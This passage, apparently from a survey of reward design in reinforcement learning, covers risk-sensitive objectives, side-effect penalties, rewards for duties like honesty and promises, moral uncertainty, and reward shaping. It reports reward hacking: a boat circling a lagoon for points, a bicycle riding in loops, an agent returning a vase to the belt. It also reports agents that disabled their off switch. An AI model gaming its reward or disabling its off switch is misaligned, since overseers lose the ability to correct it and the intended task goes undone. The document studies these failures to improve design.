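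Ávila Pires and colleagues use a distributional method, which estimates the probabilities of all possible returns for each combination of state and stock and chooses actions by comparing these distributions. Marthe and colleagues show that without the stock, tracking distributions doesn't let dynamic programming optimize any more objectives exactly. With the stock, the method can maximize the average of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value-at-risk. The gamble averages 0 over the worst half of its outcomes, so an agent maximizing that average would take the sure 5. Over the worst 95%, the gamble averages about 5.2, so an agent maximizing that average would take the gamble.

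The stock can also represent the goal of collecting a certain amount and no more. If each apple gives a reward of 1 and the agent starts with a stock of −3, aiming for a final stock of 0 means collecting exactly three apples. The same agent can collect exactly two if it starts at −2.

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested a neural-network version on small grids. One grid had a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 behind cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent at several levels of caution. At cautious settings it went to the safe exit, and it chose the risky exit more often as the setting approached the ordinary average. Sometimes it earned nothing, which is a bad result at any level of caution. Estimation errors had made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random while its negative stock grew, until no future reward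 could make up for it.

In discounted tasks that never end, the method's guarantees cover only averages of utilities with limited steepness. Whether it can optimize anything else in these tasks is an open question. For example, the guarantees cover maximizing the chance of exceeding a threshold only in tasks that end. The method also can't reliably aim for a particular spread of returns, such as 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

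In tasks of limited length without discounting, the distributional method can optimize a preference that no reward function can express. Suppose someone regards every chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable, whether it is 1% or 90%. This preference isn't the average of any utility, so a reward function can't express it even when the state includes the stock.

### Being able to return

An agent can record its past winnings, but the instruction "always be able to return to the start" concerns what could happen, and an agent can obey it without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary. An ordinary reward depends on the state s and the action a. A modal reward, R(s, a, τ), also depends on the transition function τ (tau), which describes the environment by giving the probability of each next state.

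A robot stands in a hall next to a storeroom. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the storeroom if it can get back to the hall from there, −1 if it can't, and 0 for everything else. In one house the storeroom door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot.

| Policy | Return if the door opens from both sides | Return if the door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the storeroom and stay there | 1 | −1 |
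| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |

A robot that enters and stays passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both houses, so an ordinary reward gives this policy the same return in both. The same is true of staying in the hall, so the reward must rank the two policies the same way in both houses. A complete record of the past doesn't help, because the histories are identical. Rewarding the correct button presses solved the earlier example of two buildings with different buttons, but here no reward for states and actions works in both houses. The designer could add the type of door to the state, which amounts to giving the robot the relevant part of the map.

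In their general theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous. The first part holds because the designer can put the environment's known map into the modal reward and write down the resulting numbers. The second part is true by definition, since "vacuous" means that a single ordinary reward does match the modal one in every environment. The theorem therefore matters only if there are good reasons not to work out the numbers for each environment.

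### Penalties for lost options

Research on side effects offers one such reason, because designers can't list everything an agent might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a general penalty that would make a robot walk around a vase but still let it break eggs for an omelette. At each step, the agent receives

reward − β × options lost compared with a baseline

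where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure of lost options, relative reachability, compares how easily the agent can reach each state from where it is now and from the baseline state. It then averages the losses over all states.

In the storeroom example, the baseline is staying in the hall, where the robot can reach both rooms. If the door locks behind the robot, it can no longer reach one of the two, so the average loss is 0.5. With β = 4, the reward for entering is 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1. If the door opens from both sides, the robot loses nothing and the reward is 1. The formula gives the right reward in both houses if it uses the correct map for each.

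The choice of baseline strongly affected the agent's behavior. In one of the grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt because eating it is irreversible. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. The baseline there was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, so it included a broken vase. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

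The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step, while taking delayed effects into account. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline also worked in a third world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. The agent took a slightly longer route to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it would have been stuck. A simpler penalty, which measured only how hard it was to get back to the baseline state, failed this test because both ways of pushing the box were irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

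These results, averaged over 20 runs, show that the idea can work under favorable conditions. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward instead. The exact method also compares every pair of states and needs a simulator. Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. In a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

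Alexander Turner and colleagues built on the first version of this work with a measure called attainable utility, which is based on the ability to earn many different rewards rather than the ability to reach states. It did about as well in the same tests. Between 2020 and 2022, follow-up papers by both groups and by Griffin and colleagues based penalties on possible future tasks or on distance, and moved to more complex environments.

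It is still unclear which options are worth keeping. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, although people care more about an intact vase than about a particular arrangement of dust. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Another choice is whether to penalize all changes in the available options or only losses. In one test, where the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for all changes didn't. But penalizing all changes also discourages improvements.

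### If the designer already knows the map

A designer who knows the environment could work out which states the agent can return from and write an ordinary reward based on that. For a house with one door, this is the easier solution. Skalse and Abate reply that it takes too much labor and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for unknown environments. The labor objection is the weaker one, since a computer can check which states are reachable on quite large maps.

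A better reply is that the resulting reward is correct only for the map used to create it. If someone changes the lock, the reward becomes wrong, while the modal rule remains right. An agent trained in a simulator may meet many such differences in the real world, where the danger may be greater than in the simulator. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest telling it to avoid risky states rather than unsafe ones. A risky state is one from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe state.

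They also sketch a way for the agent to learn the missing information. Alongside its main task, the agent would estimate how well it could do at a second task, such as reaching an unsafe state, using a low discount factor of 0.7. It would subtract this estimate from its main reward. Being one step from danger would then reduce the reward by 1, three steps by 0.49 and ten steps by about 0.04.

Skalse and Abate haven't tested this method. Its estimates become accurate only if the agent keeps trying every action, so a robot that learns by trial and error has to go through the door to find out that it locks. Someone still has to tell the robot in advance which mistakes are irreversible, or let it make them in a simulator first.

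## Promises and prohibitions written as rewards

A penalty that grows as danger gets closer suits a designer who wants fewer accidents, but people usually expect more of a duty. Someone who thinks lying is wrong thinks people shouldn't lie even when they would gain from it, and a promise is of little use if the person who made it can drop it for a better offer. A reward function can discourage lying and promise-breaking only through penalties that other rewards can outweigh.

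### The price of a lie

Suppose a sales robot gets a penalty of 100 for telling a lie, and one lie would earn it an extra reward of 1 per step from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, the gain totals 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200, so lying leaves the robot 100 ahead. A penalty of 250 would stop this lie but not one that earns 2 per step. At γ = 0.999, it wouldn't stop the original lie either, because the gain would total 1,000.

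A designer who knows the limits of the other rewards can set a penalty that outweighs the gain from any lie. If those rewards are always between 0 and 1, no lie can gain the robot more than 200 at γ = 0.995, so a penalty of 250 is enough. But the robot will still pass on messages that might be false. A message with a 1% chance of being a lie carries an expected penalty of only 2.5, so the robot will send it whenever it expects to gain more than that.

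With an infinite penalty for lying, no other reward can outweigh a lie, but most policies can no longer be ranked against each other. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a single lie has the same expected return, minus infinity, as a policy of lying all day. If a faulty speech program gives every policy some chance of a lie, all policies tie. Giving honesty strict priority over other rewards breaks the tie, but the robot might then stop talking.

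Adding up penalties also allows the robot to tell one lie to avoid two. Suppose an honest answer now would force the robot to tell two lies about ten steps later. With γ = 0.995 and a penalty of 250 per lie, the discounted penalty for the two later lies is about 475, compared with 250 for lying now, so the robot lies now. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor. Many deontological theories, which judge acts by duties or rules rather than by results, forbid the first lie even if it prevents two others.

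### Recasting duties as values

Philosophers have long debated a similar translation. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, "better" may mean better overall, better for the agent, or some combination of the two. To consequentialize another moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts with the best available outcomes are exactly the acts that are right under that theory.

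James Dreier gave a simple recipe for this in 1993, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. Whatever a moral theory treats as relevant about an act becomes part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, a broken promise counts as worse than any amount of other harm. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the strategy works for any plausible theory.

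If it worked for every theory whatsoever, consequentialism would be empty, since "maximize the good" would mean only "do what is right". Brown argues that it doesn't. He splits consequentialism into three conditions and looks for theories that violate each:

- Agent neutrality requires one ranking of outcomes for everyone. A theory that tells each person to avoid her own lies, even at the cost of more lies by others, seems to need a different ranking for each person.
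- The second condition rules out moral dilemmas. Someone who has made two incompatible promises may do wrong whichever she keeps, but a ranking of her options always puts at least one at the top.
- Dominance requires, roughly, that verdicts in different situations fit together as choices from a single ranking.

The first condition is the most disputed. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that even agent-neutral consequentialism can include such constraints if it assesses outcomes from a first-person perspective. Hurley instead argues that the recipe fails for Aristotle's and Kant's ethics, because it either leaves out something that is relevant according to those theories or no longer yields a substantive form of consequentialism.

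Even a moral view successfully recast as consequentialist may be far from a reward function. In a later version of the claim, quoted in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Dreier says that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Such agreement identifies the right acts but needn't rank the wrong ones, so it resembles the weaker standard for encoding a value. Brown also ranks entire possible worlds and warns against assuming that the goodness of a whole is the sum of the goodness of its parts. Using a return means making that assumption about the steps of a trajectory. Brown sets probabilities aside for simplicity, whereas a reward function has to rank gambles.

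### What a Markov reward can carry

These differences determine which recastings a designer can use:

| Feature of the duty | Can a Markov reward express it? |
|---|---|
| Each lie is bad to a limited degree | Yes, with a finite penalty |
| Only the agent's own lies count | Yes, since the reward can depend on the agent's own actions |
| An earlier promise changes what is right now | Only if the state records the promise |
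| Honesty comes before everything else | Not in general, though a large penalty can work in a known environment |
| A lie now is worse than any number of later ones | Only if the agent is very short-sighted |
| Every available option is wrong | No, since the best available option always counts as right |

The agent's own lies are easier to single out here than in the philosophical debate, because each agent can have its own reward function, but the present moment is harder to single out. With a discount factor below 0.5, one lie now outweighs lies at every later step combined. At γ = 0.4, for example, the later lies add up to 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67 of a lie now. But the same discount would give a sale ten steps away a weight of only about 0.0001.

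The designer might therefore discount lies at 0.4 and sales at 0.995. Pitis showed that no single Markov reward can combine the two consistently, and under his solution, which lets their relative weights change over time, the robot would give honesty less and less weight. But the duty requires that the lie the robot is about to tell always matter most. A commenter on the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* accepts this and represents a rigid ban on lying by preferences that change with time and put the present act first.

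Another approach is to keep the duty out of the reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, points out that an agent guided only by rewards can follow only those moral theories that can be recast as consequentialist. She describes an alternative, the "normative supervisor" developed by Neufeld and colleagues, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If the supervisor removes the option of lying, the agent can't tell one lie now to avoid two later. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* likewise has the agent optimize its task while following a separate ethical framework.

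Filters need clear rules, and rules can conflict. In Dargasz's example, a delivery robot on a narrow bridge sees someone drowning, but another person is in the way and might fall in if the robot hurries past. In her design, the robot learns from case-by-case corrections which facts create obligations and which one takes priority when obligations conflict. This gives people direct control over the priority, but they still have to decide what it should be.

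### Remembering a promise

Promises are less demanding than absolute bans in that a finite penalty may be acceptable, but they require memory. For example, a household robot might operate in a world with four states: the study, the hall, the kitchen and the garden. In the study, the robot either promises Ann to water her plants or says nothing. It then enters the hall and goes either to the kitchen to recharge or to the garden to water the plants, which ends the task.

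After a promise, going to the garden should be better. Without one, Ann would rather the robot recharged. As with the fish and meat dinners, the state has to record the past, here with a flag that shows whether the robot has promised. This turns four states into eight, though the robot never enters the study with a promise already made. Suppose recharging earns 1, watering earns 0, and recharging after a promise brings a penalty of 3:

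| | Go to the kitchen | Go to the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | −2 | 0 |
| Did not promise | 1 | 0 |

The robot now keeps any promise it makes, but it earns the most reward by never making one. The designer has left out Ann's reason for wanting the promise, which was to go out without worrying. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for making the promise, promising and watering earns a total of 2, saying nothing and recharging earns 1, and promising and recharging earns 0. Rewarding each kept promise instead would be risky, since the robot could collect the reward by promising things nobody needs.

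A robot that makes several promises needs more than one flag. Ten promises, each open or closed, have 1,024 combinations, and the designer may need a separate state for each combination at every location. Deadlines add more states. Ann may also release the robot from its promise, so the designer needs a rule for clearing the flag.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine organizes this kind of memory. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state, with two rules. One rule uses the latest transition in the world to choose the next machine state. The other selects a reward function according to how the machine state changed. The promise to Ann needs two machine states:

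| Machine state | What the robot does | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Promises | Promised | 2 |
| No promise | Recharges | No promise | 1 |
| Promised | Waters the plants | No promise | 0 |
| Promised | Recharges | No promise | −2 |

A machine with only one state is an ordinary Markov reward, so reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can, and more.

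Linear temporal logic uses no rewards at all. A designer writes a formula about the whole trajectory with the words "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", along with "not", "and", "or" and "if". The two duties become:

Always (not lie)
Always (if promise, then eventually fulfil)

The second formula has no deadline, so a robot can put off fulfilling its promise for any finite time without making the formula false. The designer can require action within two steps by replacing "eventually fulfil" with "next fulfil, or next next fulfil". A formula is either true or false of an infinite trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true.

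Scoring a policy by its probability of satisfying a rule makes an absolute ban easy to state. Suppose a robot talks forever and each statement has a one-in-a-million chance of being a lie. It will eventually lie with probability 1, so it scores 0 on "always (not lie)", while a robot that never lies scores 1. The score therefore drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the chance of lying rises above zero. Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov rewards and reward machines can't produce such jumps, because a tiny change in a policy can change its expected return only slightly. With a penalty of 250 per lie and a discount factor of γ = 0.995, the one-in-a-million liar loses only 0.05 in expected return.

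Like an infinite penalty, however, the formula can't distinguish a robot that lies once in a million statements from one that lies in every statement, since both score 0. Temporal logic also can't rank three grades of conduct when nothing happens by chance, because each trajectory is either acceptable or not. A Markov reward can rank keeping a promise above breaking it with a warning, and both above breaking it without one, provided these are different actions in a state that already records the promise.

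Some duties fit neither approach. A delivery company might require its robot to meet a promised delivery time with at least 95% probability, and give no credit for doing better. Any score for whole trajectories that favors punctual ones will rank a 99% chance of punctuality above a 95% chance. Subramani and colleagues show that a designer can express such a threshold by applying a cutoff to the expected return. They also prove that some strict priorities cannot be expressed by any method that gives each policy a single real number, which limits Dreier's recipe for absolute bans.

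Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying goals by how each can rank all policies in every environment. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express some ranking that the other two cannot. The most expressive methods can represent all the others, but the researchers suspect that none of them is practical to optimize in general. The paper covers only policies that depend on the current state of the world, so a robot with a promise to keep must be able to observe the reward machine's state.

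### Ethics as a hidden reward

So far the designer has known which duties matter. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) assume that one true ethical reward function exists but the agent can't see it. They use a partially observable Markov decision process in which the correct reward function is a hidden part of the state. The agent assigns probabilities to the hidden parts and updates them as it observes more.

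They illustrate this with Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. It can bake a cake, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is. A mistake costs nothing, and neither does asking someone which is right:

| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected return |
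|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent's best policy is to ask. In Armstrong's original version, the agent's goal was a mixture of the possible reward functions, and the mixture changed with the agent's beliefs, so it could have a reason to avoid the answer. Abel and colleagues remove that reason by keeping the true reward fixed and letting only the beliefs change.

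In their second dilemma, whether the robot should ask depends on the numbers. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a burning room, and the robot doesn't know whether the person values the robot or the object more. Asking reduces the reward by 0.5. By Abel and colleagues' figures, a long detour around the flames is worth 5.7 in either case. Without discounting, asking first is worth 5.2 if the person prefers the robot and 6.0 if the person prefers the object. The robot should therefore ask only if it is more than 62.5% sure, but not almost certain, that the person prefers the object. Abel and colleagues conclude instead that it should ask whenever there is a fire.

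The approach lets an agent learn duties that nobody programmed, which Abel and colleagues consider its main advantage over systems of fixed rules. It also assumes that the candidate reward functions use the same unit. If killing were worth 0.3 instead of 3 in the first dilemma, an agent that couldn't ask would bake a cake rather than kill.

### When moral theories have different scales

A shared unit is hard to justify for rival moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, study agents that divide their credence, or degree of belief, between several theories. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit a group of people. In one world, the agent can let this happen, divert the trolley toward two other people, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. In another version, the agent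 has to lie to a guard before it can push the man.

The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, and treats pushing as especially bad. With ten people on the main track and equal credence in both theories, the obvious method is to average the scores:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Average | Average with deontological scores × 10 |
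|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Diverting the trolley is chosen at first, but doing nothing is chosen after a change of unit that doesn't affect the deontological theory. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence rather than on the size of the numbers it assigns.

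In the first method, Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and casts votes for or against actions from a fixed budget. The learners soon learned to put all their votes on their favorite action. The theory with more credence then determined the action, however many people were on the track, and the agent almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. Facing two trolley problems in a row gave the learners some reason to save votes for a more serious case.

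The second method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how widely they typically vary. In the example above, this selects the compromise, and multiplying one theory's scores by ten has no effect. But adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and can only divert the trolley toward one person or let it hit ten. If this is the only decision, variance voting diverts the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 for utilitarians and −10 for deontologists. The utilitarian scores now vary so widely that the difference between one victim and ten becomes small after the division, and the agent does nothing.

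Removing the button from the calculation would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't know how to extend the fix to harder ones. They see such flaws as partly unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule without chance or a dictator can satisfy two other reasonable conditions at once. Variance voting also gives lying a finite penalty again. Once the measured variation settles during training, the method amounts to maximizing a single weighted reward, so even a theory that forbids lying absolutely has only limited influence.

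### Rules, results and character

The field that studies how machines can behave ethically, machine ethics, has used all these approaches. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases and sorted the relevant papers by the theory behind them:

| Basis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Values of human experts | 13 |
| Deontology | 12 |
| Consequentialism | 11 |
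| Virtue ethics | 4 |
| Unspecified | 5 |

The near tie between deontology and consequentialism is weak evidence about what researchers believe, since most papers named no theory. Vishwanath and colleagues counted a paper as deontological if it wrote down rules or norms, even if the agent then maximized a reward, and as consequentialist if it didn't. Two papers appear in two categories. Researchers changed the reward function in 22 papers, more than any other part of the system. Some of the tests had little to do with ethics, such as a robot chef learning its owner's tastes. Two others used a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts was wrong.

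Virtue ethics, the least common of the three philosophical theories, focuses on character. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules fail in unclear or changing situations, while a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit it. They would judge an agent by whether traits such as honesty last when its incentives or partners change. A high return is poor evidence that these traits will last, because an agent may be honest only when honesty increases its reward.

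One method they recommend starts from a model of virtuous behavior that gives the probability of each action. The agent then maximizes

expected return − λ × squared distance from the model's probabilities

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. In an experiment based on the video game *Papers, Please*, a higher λ brought the agent's behavior closer to the model.

An agent with such a trait becomes less honest as the reward for lying grows. Suppose the model is honest 90% of the time, λ is 10, and each lie earns g more than the truth. The best policy is then honest with probability 0.9 − g/20, or never if g is 18 or more. That gives 85% when g is 1 and 70% when g is 4. A larger λ would keep the agent more honest, but Ghasemi and Crowley note that it may also make the agent worse at its task.

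They also ask whether all such methods reduce ethics to a single number again. This method still maximizes a single number, but that number isn't an ordinary return, because the penalty depends on the probabilities of actions the agent might have taken as well as on the action it took. Subramani and colleagues prove that objectives with penalties of this general kind can express rankings that neither Markov rewards nor reward machines can.

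## Reward shaping: a learning bicycle, a racing boat and self-driving cars

Even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly can be hard to learn from. Suppose a robot chooses between two moves at each step and earns a reward only for reaching a goal ten correct moves away. Moving at random, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, and every failed attempt earns the same 0. Designers therefore often add rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping. They intend these rewards as hints, but the agent adds them to its return like any others, so a hint can change which behavior earns the highest return.

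### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) describes a simulated rider whose only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. At each step the agent observed how far the bicycle was leaning and how far the handlebars had turned, then chose how hard to turn them and whether to lean. If it steered one way, then the other, then back again and fell, it couldn't tell from the penalty which movement had caused the fall. The longest of the first 151 rides in one run was 7 meters. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they learned to balance.

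Such sparse rewards also have the advantage that whoever sets them only has to know which results are good. Randløv mentions Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself and found a better way to play one opening position than the experts had.

In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), the agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The researchers rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned rewards on half of each circle and lost none on the other half.

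Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four places in a row, followed by the goal. Each move forward or back between neighboring places gives a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. A bicycle that starts at the first place and rides straight to the goal gets an undiscounted total of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97, and each detour of one step forward and one step back lowers the total by 2.

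With a bonus of 3 for each move forward between two places, such a move earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so each detour earns 1. The bicycle can always increase its return by making another detour before it finishes, and if it never finishes, its return grows without limit.

A discount can hide this mistake. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is still best, because each detour delays the reward of 100. At γ = 0.999, the delay reduces the reward's discounted value so little that circling forever is best.

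### Paying for improvement and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), in this case a measure of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the bonus when it moves to a more promising state and pays it back when it retreats. To see the effect on the return, take three steps from s₀ to s₃ and discount each bonus in the usual way:

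[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every trajectory that starts at s₀, so all policies keep their order. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, the best policies stay the same whatever the transition probabilities are.

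For the four places, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gives the goal 9 as well. A move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a detour again costs 2:

| Ride | Original rewards | Bonus for moving forward | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
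| Back and forth forever | Falls without limit | Grows without limit | Falls without limit |

The potentials add 9 to every ride that reaches the goal, which is the difference in potential between the goal and the start.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, individual steps around a loop can earn positive bonuses under this method, although people sometimes say that loops earn none. Suppose a robot stands still in a state with a potential of −10, and γ is 0.9. It receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. The discounted bonuses add up to 10 over an endless task, but any other policy starting from that state collects the same total, so standing still gives no advantage.

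Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends only on the transition and doesn't have the potential form, then for some transition probabilities and original rewards, the agent's best policy with the bonus is suboptimal under the original rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best.

The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in a particular environment. If Klassen's forward bonus were 1 instead of 3, a detour would lower the total reward by 1, and riding straight to the goal would still be best. But if the penalty for each move were only 0.25, a detour with the same bonus would add 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the bicycle would circle again. A designer therefore has to check such a bonus against the actual environment, which isn't necessary for a bonus based on a potential.

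### Different numbers, the same value

The best potential is the highest expected return available from each state. In Klassen's example, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four places and 0 for the goal. With these potentials, each move toward the goal earns 0, including the last one, and each move back earns −2, so the agent can recognize a mistake after a single step. But a designer who knows these values already knows how to solve the task, so in practice the potential has to be a rough estimate.

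Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential. In another test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so the state recorded which flags it already had and the potential depended on them. Klassen concludes that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find useful hints.

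The two sets of rewards in the bicycle example rank all rides in the same order, so by the strict standard they encode the same value, though they look unrelated. One subtracts 1 for every move between places and adds 100 at the end, while the other gives nothing for progress and subtracts 2 for retreat.

A designer therefore can't tell what someone values just by looking at which states earn a reward. A reward for passing a halfway point may be there because someone values reaching that point, or it may be a hint to guide the agent, which a later deduction cancels. Anyone who tries to infer a reward from a person's choices has the same difficulty telling ends from means.

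The designer should also keep the original reward separate from the hint. Then, if the goal moves to the other end of the row, the designer only needs to change the original reward. The old potentials may slow learning, but they can't change the best policy. If the designer had kept only the combined numbers, 0 and −2, the bicycle would still be sent to the old goal.

### Where the guarantee stops

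The proof holds only if the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes or is the same for every policy, and neither is guaranteed in a task that ends. Suppose a ride can end at home, for a reward of 2, or in a ditch near the goal, for a reward of 0. If the potential measures closeness to the goal, it might be 0 at the start and at home but 9 in the ditch. Without discounting, the total reward, including shaping, is then 9 for ending in the ditch and 2 for getting home.

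The usual solution, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The agent then loses all the bonuses it has collected if it falls into the ditch. Designers also stop episodes after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that real learning programs always have such a limit, so the last state can bias the result in these episodes too.

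However, if the only original reward is for reaching the goal, setting the final potential to zero gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. The hint still helps a learner that updates its estimates after each step, but not one that only compares whole attempts. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes this problem and leaves the final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee.

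Adding a constant to every reward can cause a related problem. In an endless task with a discount, it raises all returns equally. But Knox explains in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that it can change the best policy when some trajectories are longer than others. In the bicycle example, adding 2 to every reward would change the reward for each move from −1 to +1, and the best policy would be never to arrive.

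The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a program will find the best policy. According to Knox, one of the theorem's often overlooked assumptions is that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state or state-action pair, as in a table. For such a learner, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with better estimates. A neural network generalizes from one state to others, and it has to approximate the original values minus the potentials, which may be easier or harder than approximating the original values. Errors in this approximation can lead to a different policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a humanoid robot learning to walk, most earlier tests used small grids, and robotics researchers mostly rely on ordinary hints.

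Some researchers have tried to make the hint depend on the action as well, so that it can include advice such as "brake here". *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the designer must then remove the potential from the learned values before using them to choose actions. It adds that Behboudian and colleagues found in a 2022 paper that one method for converting arbitrary advice into potentials changes the best policy after all.

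### The boat race

The best-known case of an agent going in circles comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training an agent to play it. Most people would think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

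The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that wasn't based on a potential. This explains why the boat circled, but replacing the points with differences in potential wouldn't have fixed it. Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, and here there was no original reward for finishing, so all policies would have had the same return. The researchers first needed a reward for the race itself, such as a penalty for each second before the finish.

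OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race, or from human judgments of its attempts. It also suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, though an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might underestimate how serious that mistake is when more is at stake. Learned rewards can also contain errors that an agent can exploit, as happens with the scores used to train language models.

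### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

A game score is an easy target for criticism because nobody wrote it to train an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined rewards that researchers had designed for the purpose. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied 10 in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight "sanity checks", most of which don't require training an agent. Seven of them produced these results:

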